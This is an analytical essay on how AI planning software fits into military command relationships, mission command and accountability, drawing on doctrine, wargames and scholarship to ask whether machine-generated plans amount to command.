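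| Who can refuse | Nobody, if the request meets the rules | The Navy commander, if he lacks the means or has other assigned tasks | The Navy commander |
| Time to set up | Hours or days | Hours or days | None |
| Time for each request | Seconds or minutes | Minutes, or longer if there is a dispute | Minutes or hours |

The times are rough estimates, since they depend on the staffs and radios involved.

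For the pool, the joint commander might order the Navy to make six drone flights available tonight and give TACON of each flight to whichever listed commander has the highest-priority task. Doctrine already allows TACON over aircraft sorties, so the colonel could direct this flight without taking over the drone's unit. The order would have to specify when TACON passes from one commander to the next, because two commanders are not allowed to hold the same command relationship over the same force at once. If the Navy wants to be able to recall the drone when small boats appear, the joint commander has to write that exception into the rules beforehand.

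Under a support relationship, the Navy commander keeps the drone and uses it to help the colonel. Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper on lessons from joint task forces, recommends that commanders get access to each other's forces in this way instead of owning them. If the Navy commander cannot meet the colonel's request, either of them can take the matter to the joint commander, who has to find a solution.

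DARPA's marketplace resembles a support relationship, because the supplier promises a result and chooses the method. CSBA's proposed software more closely resembles TACON, because its plans specify the units, tactics and movements. If the colonel has only a support relationship with the Navy, she can use her software to request two hours of surveillance and suggest a particular drone, but the Navy commander may send another drone or use a different sensor.

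With no standing arrangement, the colonel has to ask each time. The joint commander could give someone coordinating authority, which the Joint Staff J7 explains can require the two sides to consult but cannot make them agree. If the Navy commander says yes, he would probably keep control of the drone and order the flight himself, because a commander with OPCON can delegate within his own command and the colonel is outside it.

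Software could make this consent much faster. The destroyer's program might offer the drone automatically whenever radar shows no small boats within 20 kilometres. The Navy commander would have consented in advance through the bidding rule and could still change the rule or withdraw the drone. But he would be relying on the rule to weigh the colonel's road against his ship's safety. If the Army scores the road at eight out of ten and the Navy scores its own task at six, comparing the scores is of little use unless both services use the same scale. The joint commander should set that scale, or at least the order of priorities.

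None of the three arrangements automatically gives the drone a route. The joint commander usually makes the air component commander responsible for the airspace, and some routes may cross another country. ACK deliberately left route planning to a separate DARPA programme.

The case is harder if the drone belongs to a different combatant command. Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Combatant commands*, only the secretary of defense can authorise the transfer of an assigned force between those commands, using procedures the president has approved. The secretary can instead establish a support relationship between the two commanders. In either case, the colonel's software could identify the drone, but the local joint commander could not add it to his pool on his own authority.

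Congress may also change which command has authority over such units. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that a Senate defence bill would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. If that command kept authority over drones during operations, commanders could more often be borrowing them from outside their own command.

### Taking units apart during a mission

Clark and colleagues want units to join and leave force packages repeatedly during a mission. That could conflict with the limits of operational control (OPCON), which American officers have long interpreted in different ways.

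In *Understanding OPCON*, Berry (2010) complained that joint commanders routinely broke up units attached to them because they believed OPCON allowed it. He argued that it does not, since doctrine excludes "internal organization" from OPCON. In his example, a joint commander has OPCON of three Army brigades and a Marine expeditionary unit, which has its own infantry, aircraft and supplies. The commander may put the whole Marine unit under the TACON of one brigade but, on Berry's reading, may not give its aircraft to one brigade and its infantry to another.

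Officers who disagree can point out that OPCON includes the powers to prescribe the chain of command and to organise forces "within the command". Berry replied that "the command" means the joint force as a whole, so a joint commander may arrange the attached units in relation to one another but may not reorganise them internally. Berry also did not accept that a commander may do anything doctrine does not prohibit.

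Section 164 gives Berry some support. Congress listed organising forces within a command as one power, and put internal organisation in a separate item about administration and support. The second item's mention of internal organisation would be largely unnecessary if the first already covered it. The 2013 edition of Joint Publication 1, published after Berry wrote, also kept the exclusion of internal organisation from OPCON. But the U.S. Army's *Command & Support Relationships* chart words the exclusion slightly differently, saying that OPCON does not include internal organisation "in and of itself". This leaves room for a superior to add it, and joint doctrine allows a combatant commander to delegate it specifically.

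Under CSBA's proposal, the colonel's authority to split up units as her software suggests depends largely on how the original order describes them. Suppose the joint commander attaches twelve drones to her force as one squadron with its own commander. If her software splits them among three cells, she may be reorganising the squadron without authority. If the joint commander attaches them as twelve separate units, the same split is ordinary organisation under OPCON. He could also give her TACON over individual flights, so that each drone does its task and returns to an unchanged squadron.

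Berry's practical argument is that forces contribute most when commanders use them as their services designed them to be used. This argument is weaker for drones designed to be constantly recombined. But it still matters that OPCON excludes logistics, because the squadron would have to send fuel and spare parts to wherever the software had moved its drones.

Frequent recombination is also a reason to delegate authority in advance. Suppose the software changes a force package four times in a night and borrows two units each time, which makes eight requests. If each owner agrees 90% of the time, and the answers are independent, the colonel has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting all eight units. If each answer takes five minutes and the requests go out one after another, she also spends 40 minutes waiting. Sending each pair of requests together would cut the wait to 20 minutes but would not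 make the owners more likely to agree.

### When communications decide who commands

Under context-centric C3, software regroups forces around commanders who can still reach them. For example, a colonel might lose contact with the far bank of a river, where a lieutenant has a working link to a Navy drone. The lieutenant can send the drone instructions, but someone still has to give her the legal authority to do so.

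The U.S. Air Force's conditions-based authorities are a partial precedent. A commander writes them into a plan, often for a limited time, so that subordinates can act when particular conditions arise. The Air Force expects to delegate more in this way when an enemy disrupts communications, and warns that giving subordinates too little authority may tempt them to exceed it. It also thinks OPCON or TACON may be too broad or too narrow for a commander who is cut off, so it prefers a written order that lists the specific powers delegated.

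The joint commander could use the same method for the lieutenant. He might order that if the colonel loses contact for ten minutes, the senior officer still in contact with a pool drone gets TACON of its flight until 5.00. The software would detect that this condition had been met and identify the officer, but the officer's authority would come from the joint commander's order.

The case is different if the software is allowed to choose the lieutenant over a captain because it predicts she will have a better radio link. Prescribing the chain of command is one of the command functions in section 164, and doctrine includes it in OPCON. A rule that ranks officers by link quality might still be lawful if the joint commander has approved it and limited the choice to officers he considers capable. An unrestricted choice by the software would be much harder to reconcile with the current rules. The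 Air Force expects commanders to consider whether subordinates have the skill and resources to direct an operation before delegating authority to them, and a good radio link is poor evidence of either.

The other two arrangements work less well when communications fail. Under a support relationship, the drone's crew could keep helping the lieutenant if their orders let them answer her requests directly, but the two sides might be unable to reach the joint commander to settle a dispute. If the lieutenant needs consent for each request and the Navy commander is out of contact, there may be nobody in her cell who can give that consent.

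Even an order written in advance can fail if two officers have different information about the links. The colonel's transmissions might still reach the drone while its replies do not reach her. Her software would keep sending it along the road, while the lieutenant's software, following the ten-minute rule, would send it to watch the bridge. The order must therefore specify whose instructions the drone's crew should follow, for example the colonel's until they have confirmed the handover to the lieutenant.

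## Mission command when software plans the details

A joint commander can write down in advance who takes over when the radios fail, but not what that officer should do about events nobody foresaw. Western armies rely on mission command for such events, letting subordinates choose the method. Clark and colleagues doubt that this will work for small, isolated units in a fast war, and propose planning software as the remedy.

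### Prussian origins

Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in October 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau came to think that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and so would respond faster to threats and opportunities if they could decide for themselves. The Prussians debated the idea for decades, practised it in wars against Denmark, Austria and France, and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. The German name for it is *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics".

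Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because each major battle created a new situation. In an 1869 passage quoted in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), he wrote that higher authorities should issue shorter and more general orders, and that each level below should add only the precision it needs. He also warned that a commander who constantly intervenes in person takes over other people's work, makes them less effective, and gives himself more tasks than he can complete.

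*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, connects mission command to technology. Nineteenth-century armies moved too fast, and over too great a distance, for one headquarters to direct the fighting. If that was the only reason to delegate, better communications could remove it. The article quotes a 1990s prediction that mission command would disappear with the last company that lacked digital equipment.

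### What a subordinate may decide

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

The intent should fit in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Our colonel's intent might be to get the supply column across the river by morning, with the far bank safe enough for trucks to unload. A mission order tells each unit what to do, when, where and, above all, why, but not how. In April 1864, the Union general Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, and told him he was free to do so "in your own way". Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Under mission command, the subordinate writes the plan, but a superior can still review it.

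Subordinates have both permission and a duty to exercise disciplined initiative. They follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. Before departing from it, they consider whether the change would serve the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units. If they cannot reach their commander, the Army expects them to act and report later.

Mission command takes trust, which units build through training and shared experience. Superiors also have to accept some risk and stand by subordinates who make honest mistakes in training. But the Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter central control, because many units have to act together in a short time.

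### The case against junior leaders planning alone

Clark and colleagues accept that units will lose contact with headquarters and that junior leaders will have to take charge. They worry, as they do about self-synchronization, that leaders without a planning staff will decide badly or predictably. Mission command "as currently practiced" would then undermine the decision-making advantage that mosaic warfare is meant to provide.

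The proposal for human command and machine control would put a copy of the planning software in every cell, so that even very junior leaders can manage a varied force. This is meant to make mission command workable, and one diagram in the proposal describes the commander's input as "mission-command style task orders".

The concern is plausible, but they give little evidence for it. In their own third wargame, leaving tactics to subordinates sped up the traditional team. The Army's manual also includes a case that is evidence against it. On the night of 9 July 1943, high winds scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. The most exaggerated German reports overstated their numbers tenfold, and some defenders surrendered to much smaller forces.

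These junior leaders had no staff, and they caused the kind of confusion that Clark and colleagues want. But the Army chose the story because it ended well, and the paratroopers could do useful damage without much coordination. A lieutenant who must combine drones, jammers and mortars faces a harder planning problem, and software would probably help her more.

Software could also make plans predictable in a new way. If every cell runs the same program, an enemy who captures a copy can learn which plans it favours. Programmers could add some randomness, but a program that often picked its second-best plan would be less useful.

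### One lost connection, two kinds of software

A mission order lets the subordinate decide how to carry it out, while the software's plans specify units, tactics and movements. This need not be a loss for the lieutenant in charge of a cell, who has no staff and can treat the plan as staff advice. But once she approves it, the section leaders below her receive it as an order, and it may specify details they used to decide themselves.

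How much freedom anyone keeps depends on the rules built into the software. Suppose the colonel wants the supply column across the river by morning and has ordered the lieutenant to take the road bridge intact by 4.30. At 4.10 jamming cuts off the lieutenant, who is on the far bank with an engineer section, four drones and a mortar team. A drone then shows that the middle of the road bridge has collapsed. Trucks could use a railway bridge two kilometres upstream if the engineers laid planks between the rails.

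With software that serves her, the lieutenant enters a new task, to secure the railway bridge and check it for explosives. The software proposes three plans. She picks one but moves the mortars behind an embankment that isn't on the map. She could also have written her own plan or set off without one. When the connection returns, the software sends the colonel a report of what she has done.

If the software binds the lieutenant, only the colonel can enter tasks. The software lowers its estimate of success and suggests another route to the collapsed bridge. The lieutenant can reject this plan, but she will only get another for the same bridge. The drones and mortars accept only targets and positions from an approved plan, so she will not have their help if she goes to the railway bridge. The Army would expect her to depart from her orders, but her equipment would make that harder.

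The two versions could use the same planning algorithm. They differ in whether the lieutenant may set tasks, edit plans and use her units outside a plan. Clark and colleagues' proposal contains elements of both. They compare a capable unit to a ride-hailing driver who uses local knowledge to avoid traffic instead of following the app's directions, so the person on the spot decides how to do the task. But their wargame barred players from writing their own plans, which would have bound the lieutenant. The rule reflects the same distrust of human habits as the criticism of mission command.

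Some restrictions make sense, because the lieutenant could get her own engineers killed by acting on her own initiative if the colonel's artillery is due to shell the railway embankment at 4.45. The software should warn her about the last fire plan it received, and it might reasonably block her mortars from firing across a no-fire line. It can do both without choosing her route.

Software can also constrain officers who are free to overrule it. Suppose it gives its plan a 60% chance of success, and the lieutenant chooses another plan and fails. An inquiry will have a record of the 60% estimate, but not of everything she saw and heard that night. Officers who expect to justify every departure from a recommendation will probably make fewer of them. According to the Defence Horizon article, junior leaders are likely to follow AI recommendations with less scrutiny as their confidence in the systems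 grows, especially when time is short.

### More information going up, less coming down

Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that AI can strengthen mission command by controlling who receives what information. They want detailed data to flow up from the field and short, selected guidance to flow down. In the first step, "condensation", software turns video, reports and sensor readings into organised records. In the second, "distillation", it uses those records to answer the questions a commander has marked as most important. A battalion commander might get one message saying that the main supply route is blocked and recommending another within four hours, instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges.

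This could help the lieutenant, since short messages are easier to send over a weak connection and quicker to read under fire. Matei and Reed also want the software to provide "options, not directives", as the serving version does. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) expect AI to augment mission command, with platoon leaders refining options that algorithms prepare. An article in the online defence publication War on the Rocks calls the combination of flexible force packages, AI-assisted command and control, and mission command a powerful basis for manoeuvre warfare.

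But Matei and Reed's scheme fits awkwardly with the Army doctrine they cite. The Army wants information to reach the lowest possible level, so that subordinates can make their own decisions. A program that sends the lieutenant only what she needs for the road bridge might leave out the railway bridge, which matters only if her task becomes impossible. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning that systems gain power over people by filtering what they see without showing what was left out. The lieutenant's software could reduce this risk by letting her search everything it holds, even if it displays only a small part.

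Matei and Reed's evidence is mainly about speed. In a simulation run by students at the US Military Academy, AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. That gain is useful, but it is not evidence that junior officers decided more for themselves. Matei and Reed also propose measuring users' trust partly by how often they adopt the software's recommendations. A lieutenant who correctly rejected a bad plan would lower the trust score. A better test of delegation would count how many decisions officers made at each level and how often superiors reversed those decisions.

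The data that flows upward also makes it easier for superiors to intervene, as they did from helicopters over Vietnam. Matei and Reed acknowledge the temptation to intervene. Colonel Mark Boone, writing in the Marine Corps Gazette, thinks that two decades of live drone video and reliable communications have already led colonels to make decisions that belong to captains. He also attributes the shift to strict efforts to avoid civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, which led senior officers to keep the authority to approve strikes. His account is an officer's judgement and includes no counts of decisions, but if he is right about the second cause, changing the software alone would not reverse the trend.

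Johnson calls senior officers who direct small units from afar "tactical generals". He admits that a general knows his own intent better than anyone and that a timely intervention may help. AI also weakens one of Moltke's objections, because it could let a general follow many more units before becoming overwhelmed. Moltke's other objection, that intervention makes subordinates less effective, still applies. Johnson expects that young officers whose superiors make the difficult decisions will lack experience when communications fail and they have to decide alone.

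Planning software could have the same effect even if no general interferes. A lieutenant who has always chosen from three prepared plans may be unable to make one herself when the software breaks down. Better software would make the problem worse, because she would have fewer reasons to practise. Armies could respond by training officers to plan without it, much as they still teach map reading to soldiers who have satellite navigation.

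### Judgement in situations nobody has seen before

Johnson argues more broadly that software cannot replace human judgement in new situations. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but in war the enemy tries to change the rules, and similar events can have different causes. People can look for the explanation that best fits the odd facts, and they draw on experience, culture and emotion, which Boyd grouped under orientation. Johnson also doubts that armies can safely confine AI to small tactical decisions, because a tactical mistake can have strategic consequences.

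One of Johnson's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an automated system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the warning to be false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch. Johnson also mentions a 2003 case in which a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a friendly aircraft, its operators failed to correct the mistake, and the pilot died. The two cases show that people can catch or miss a machine's error, but not how often they do either.

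Johnson limits his argument to narrow AI and describes its algorithms as static and isolated from their wider surroundings. This description fits the software that Clark and colleagues designed better than it fits the general-purpose models of 2026, which can work on problems unlike those in their training data. Johnson's claim that machines cannot exercise such judgement is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. He is still right that deception and missing information make judgement harder for machines, but they make it harder for people too. An army could now test whether a lieutenant or a program copes better with a collapsed bridge and an unreliable report.

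### Can a machine follow intent?

Following intent involves more than meeting stated requirements. Suppose the software has to plan how to take the bridge intact by 4.30 with no more than two casualties. It proposes hitting the guards' truck with a small missile as the truck crosses. The plan meets all three requirements, but the burning wreck would block the supply column. The colonel never said that the bridge had to be clear, because any officer who knew about the column would have understood that.

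Programmers could add a requirement that the roadway stay clear, but the next operation would have other unstated conditions. Armies deal with this through common training and experience, which lead officers to make similar assumptions about what an order leaves unstated. Jensen and Kwon suggest a comparable approach for machines. A soldier would state the objective, its wider purpose, and any limits and preferences, and the machine would estimate the chance of success. They think this could work if the soldier and the machine shared a set of reference points, so they want the Army to record how its people make decisions in exercises and wargames.

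They report no trial of the idea. A general-purpose model can already accept a purpose stated in ordinary language and might well infer that a wreck would block the trucks. But a machine trained on records of past decisions may learn what officers usually do without learning when they should do something else. That would bring back the predictability that worries Clark and colleagues.

Following intent also requires recognising when an order no longer serves its purpose, as the lieutenant did when she turned to the railway bridge. This is harder than noticing the wreck. An army could test it by giving officers and software the same orders, then changing the situation so that the original task becomes pointless in some cases and only more difficult in others. Testers would count how often each continued a pointless task and how often each abandoned one that still mattered. The second error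 is as important as the first, because a unit that gives up its task too readily may leave others exposed.

Clark and colleagues left the choice of tasks to the commander, so they did not design their software to pass such a test. The lieutenant would get help with the staff work but would still have to decide for herself when to depart from her orders. A later version that could make that decision for her would be choosing the tasks as well as the means.

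## Whether machine control amounts to command

Choosing the lieutenant's tasks is clearly part of a commander's work, and Clark and colleagues did not give that job to their software. The jobs they did give it are harder to classify. It chooses units, suggests tactics, divides a large force among several commanders when communications are poor and, at a later stage, issues the orders. Whether any of this amounts to command depends on what counts as command, and military writers have offered at least three tests.

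Under an authority test, an act is command only if whoever performs it holds lawful authority over the troops. Under a novelty test, creating a new plan is command and carrying out an existing one is control. Under a stakes test, command means deciding questions of value or risk, such as how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth.

| What the software does | Authority test | Novelty test | Stakes test |
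|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses units | Not command | Command if the combination is new | Command if tasks compete for the same units |
| Suggests tactics | Not command | Command if no drill or plan provides for them | Command if the safer tactic is less likely to work |
| Divides the force | Not command | Command, unless an officer set the rule | Command if one cell gets less than it needs |
| Issues orders | Not command | Control, if it sends an approved plan unchanged | Not command, if a person chose the plan |

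Issuing orders is the only function that fails all three tests, although it sounds the most like command. Issuing an order is much like what a radio operator does when reading out a colonel's order.

### Three tests that disagree

Under the authority test, software never commands, even if it plans a whole campaign. American law assigns each combatant command to an officer, and NATO's definition of C2, which C2COE repeats in an article on AI, requires a commander. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because a captain has to build a crew that can act responsibly without her. Filler argues that a commander who delegates the execution of a task to a subordinate or a machine remains responsible for it.

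The authority test helps an inquiry after an accident but is less helpful to someone designing the system. A program that adjusts a timetable and a program that picks the objectives of a war both lack lawful authority, so the test does not distinguish between them. It also covers only the authority a commander holds, while the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a gap between that authority and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

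The novelty test comes from Pigeau and McCann's table of commanding and controlling acts. Software that sends the nearest infantry company because a rule requires it is controlling, but if it combines a jammer with two ground robots in a way no drill provides for, it is doing something the table lists under commanding. CSBA wanted the software to produce unusual plans, so by this test the software comes closest to command when it works as intended.

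Pigeau and McCann would reject that conclusion, since they reserve command for people. They write that "algorithms do not set their own initial conditions", and could credit any originality in the plan to the programmers. Crediting the programmers is reasonable for software with fixed rules, but less convincing when they have never heard of this bridge and could not have predicted the plan. Their position is then like that of a staff college teacher, who does not invent everything her former students later do.

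They also accept that people sometimes act only as extensions of a control system, like an officer who relays an order without changing it. If the colonel approves a plan unread, the software has created the plan and she has done something close to relaying it. Her approval does start the plan, and the table counts starting a process as an act of command. But unlike their soldier with the rifle, she has not judged whether the act is safe, so she has done only part of what commanding involves.

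The result of the stakes test depends on who set the weights in the software. In the auction, a rule about the order of tasks gave the bridge more than five times the value of the road. The choice of tactics also depends on the weights. Suppose the software has two ways to clear the guards. An infantry rush has a 90% chance of success and would lose four soldiers on average. Sending ground robots first has an 80% chance and would lose one. To rank the two, the software has to weigh soldiers' lives against the chance of success. If it takes *w* points off a plan's score for each soldier the plan is expected to lose, the rush scores 90 − 4*w* and the robots score 80 − *w*. The rush ranks higher only if *w* is below about 3.3.

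The colonel has settled the question if she chose *w*, or if the software shows her both plans with their figures and she picks one. If a programmer chose *w* two years earlier, he settled part of it, probably without imagining anything like this bridge. If the software learned *w* from records of past operations, somebody chose the records but nobody chose *w*, so the case for saying that the software made the judgement is strongest there.

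It also matters whether anyone can review the weight. A colonel who can look up *w* and change it accepts some responsibility for it by leaving it alone. If she cannot see it, she is approving a judgement about her soldiers' lives without knowing what it is. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, states that technical performance without auditability "reduces command authority to observation". That seems right for a weight like *w*, but it is too strong as a general rule, because commanders lose no authority by trusting a formula they have not audited to convert litres of fuel into kilometres of range.

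The three tests can therefore give different answers about the same choice of tactics. It is not command under the authority test, because the software holds no authority. It is command under the novelty test if the tactic is new. Under the stakes test, it may be command by a programmer who no longer works on the system. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes a similar shift, in which authority moves to the earlier stages of design and authorisation and spreads across designers, commanders and operators. It predicts that this will make C2 less coherent and responsibility for the system's actions less clear.

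### Staff officers frame options too

A defender of the proposal can answer much of this by pointing to the colonel's staff. Commanders have long chosen among plans prepared by others. *What about Military Decision-Making?* traces the American planning procedure to the Prussian general staff of the late 19th century. A major on the colonel's staff picks the infantry company, suggests the tactics, discards the options he considers hopeless before she sees them, and writes the orders. His preferences may affect how many soldiers die, but nobody says he commands the force.

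This reply defeats any argument that software commands merely because it narrows the choice. It is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because staff officers have sometimes come close to commanding. During the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, the German high command sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, a staff officer, to visit its armies in France. He had only spoken instructions, and historians still dispute how much they allowed him to decide. On 9 September he told the First Army's chief of staff that the army had to retreat, and it did. Hentsch had a large part in deciding whether the army would go on attacking, although he had no troops of his own. A German inquiry in 1917 found that he had not exceeded his authority.

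A staff officer's legal position and his working relationship with the commander together normally keep him from commanding. It is easy to give software the same legal position, but harder to reproduce the working relationship.

A colonel's staff takes hours to prepare a plan and usually brings her questions along the way, so she has shaped the plan before she approves it. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the American policy research institute CSIS, describes AI as compressing decision timelines from days to minutes, but also calls for people to verify the AI's recommendations. Both are possible only if plans arrive no faster than people can check them.

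Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is an extreme case. A review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) repeats figures from a book by Anthony King, who studies war and the armed forces. According to these figures, Lavender produced 428 targets a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that each target was male before authorising a strike. At that rate, one officer could clear a day's list in under two and a half hours. The Israeli military has said that such systems are only tools for its analysts. A human staff could also produce a list that an officer approved without thought, but it would struggle to produce 428 new names every day.

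The law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, helps to explain why a quick approval gives the colonel so little control. Under this law, the number of different responses available to a regulator limits how far it can control outcomes. Suppose a plan can go wrong in twelve ways, each needing a different correction, and the colonel can only approve it, reject it or reorder the tasks. With these three responses, she cannot reduce the results to fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, and she may want only one of them. To get that one every time, she would need twelve responses. When she works with a staff, she has many more than three, because she can ask for another route, swap two platoons or move the start time.

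Ashby's law also supports automation. A force facing an enemy who can do many different things needs many different responses, and people planning by hand may not produce enough of them. The law therefore favours using software to regulate the battle, but it counts against giving the colonel only an approve button to regulate that software. The arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because the same correction often works for several problems. For example, rejecting the plan is a good response to several of the twelve problems if there is time to make another.

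The colonel can also ask the major why he dropped the ford, but his answer may not be the real reason, since people often justify a choice after making it. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can keep a fuller record of what it considered and rejected. He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. A complete log gives an inquiry evidence against the colonel, but does not help her at 4.00 in the morning if she has no time to read it.

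Explanations can help the colonel earlier, but their purpose matters. Clark and colleagues wanted the software to explain how important each unit in an unusual force package was, partly to make commanders less inclined to break up the packages. An explanation designed to win acceptance may differ from one designed to help the colonel find a mistake. An article in War on the Rocks raises the concern that commanders could become the agents of an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Filler would sometimes prefer a simpler system whose behaviour the commander can predict. However, an enemy may be able to predict it too.

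The major and the colonel have probably attended the same schools. She may also know that the major is careless about fuel and too fond of night attacks, and can allow for it. Officers could learn a program's habits in exercises, much as they learn a colleague's, but an update might change them overnight. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) warns that users without training in AI and analytical reasoning tend to let models replace critical thinking. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff proposes that armies judge the "cognitive fit" of the people and the software together, as well as the model's reliability. This would suit the colonel, who may get better results from a slightly less accurate program whose errors she can recognise.

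Staff work also trains future commanders, since a major learns to plan by having his plans rejected. Moral judgement is at stake as well as planning. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that it too needs practice, and may weaken when checklists and prompts replace it.

The comparison is weakest on accountability. If the major hides a risk to get his favourite plan approved, he knows he may lose his post. Engineers can correct a program, and an inquiry can question the people who built and certified it, but those people may be far away and may have worked on separate parts. Filler argues that this leaves no gap in responsibility, because the officer who relied on the program is still responsible. He treats trusting an algorithm without questioning it as morally the same as ordering an attack based on an unverified report, and he cites the political theorist Toni Erskine, who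 calls such deference abdication rather than delegation.

The comparison of software to a military staff fits best when a commander can question the software, edit its plans and slow it down. It fits CSBA's wargames less well, because players there could do much less of this. In both cases, the software has no legal authority of its own.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide the work differently. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. A summary from Georgia Tech lists four components of a decision: data, prediction, judgement and action. In the bridge example, the data are the drone pictures, the prediction is an 80% chance of success, the judgement is that the bridge is worth the risk, and the action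 is the attack. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an everyday example. An AI may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

On this account, planning software that only predicted would not be commanding. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate" in a passage reprinted by the website OODA Loop, so commanders would not necessarily decide better. They conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

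But CSBA's software ranks plans as well as making predictions, and a ranking needs weights like *w*, which are judgements somebody made in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with a passage from Clausewitz, who wrote that no model of war can support a commander at all times, because talent and genius will sometimes take him outside it. Similarly, a weight that was sensible for most river crossings may be wrong for this one.

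A machine can also predict judgements. Suppose an app detects that its owner takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, and starts telling him when to take one. It will usually be right, even though it has no preference of its own about getting wet. But it will be wrong on the day he wears a new suit and would want an umbrella at 10%. Planning software could likewise learn which plans the colonel tends to approve and list those first. The values would still be hers in a sense, but they would be drawn from her past decisions, and she might have decided differently tonight. In an article for CSIS, James Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to become increasingly blurred.

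The stakes test handles this case reasonably well. The colonel is still making the judgement if she knows that the software imitates her earlier choices and can override it when the circumstances differ. But if she takes the ranking for an objective measure of quality, the decision comes from her old habits rather than her judgement.

### Whether machines can reason like commanders

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, raise a more basic objection in *We’ll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argue that command needs abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. Induction generalises from past cases. If the guards on the bridge have changed shift at 4.00 for ten nights running, they will probably do so tonight. Abduction looks for the best explanation of a surprising fact. If nobody comes at 4.00, the relief may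 be late, or the enemy may have abandoned the bridge or set an ambush. The ten earlier nights are little help in choosing among these explanations. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data and computing power cannot make AI fit for command decisions, even tactical ones.

People use induction too. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* notes that intelligence officers rely on it when they analyse an enemy's recent operations. Hunter and Bowen make the stronger claim that command needs several kinds of inference and the judgement to know when to use each. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* quotes this passage with approval.

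Like Johnson, Hunter and Bowen aimed their argument at narrow AI, and it has become dated in the same way. In their notes they dismiss general AI as science fiction, but general-purpose models can now suggest several explanations for an odd fact and propose a way to choose between them. At the bridge, such a model might recommend sending a drone to look for tyre tracks. How a system learned does not determine what kinds of reasoning it can perform afterwards.

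Hunter and Bowen also appeal to undecidability in their notes. This is the mathematical finding that, for some questions, no procedure gives the correct answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such questions, and war is surely no simpler. But undecidability only rules out a method that always works. Human generals don't have such a method either, and a machine could outperform them without one.

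Even if Hunter and Bowen were right about AI's limits, they would have shown that AI commands badly, not that it does not command, since a bad commander still commands. The objection is a reason to keep software away from certain decisions, whether people call those decisions command or control.

### Command as collective work

Anthony King starts from organisations rather than logic. In earlier work on generals, he argued that modern command has become collective, with commanders sharing decisions among deputies and staff. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) concludes that AI will not replace human commanders. His preface, as quoted in a set of reader's notes with the same title, presents AI as "a manifestation of collective human expertise". On this view, the planning software is the stored work of many people, including programmers, officers who supplied data, and the company that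 assembled it. According to PRIO's review, King counts even a commander's deference to the software as a collective human act.

This corrects the habit of talking about software as if nobody had made it, and draws attention to people the colonel will never meet. King is reportedly concerned that military and technology companies now form hybrid teams, which give private firms more influence over strategy. If a contractor's engineer set the weight *w*, then someone outside the armed forces made part of a decision about soldiers' lives.

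King's view makes it too easy to conclude that people are in charge. Every machine is the product of human work, so no possible system could be evidence against his view. A theory of command ought to explain the difference between a colonel who studies a plan for an hour and an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, even though both are taking part in a collective human activity. PRIO's reviewer similarly complains that King mentions automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine recommends) only once and never applies it to his own cases.

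Other writers expect the boundary between human and machine to disappear. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up existing procedures. At the bridge, the colonel may notice that the guards look tired, and the software may estimate how that affects their reaction time. If the major then suggests waiting an hour, nobody could say afterwards which of the three had the idea.

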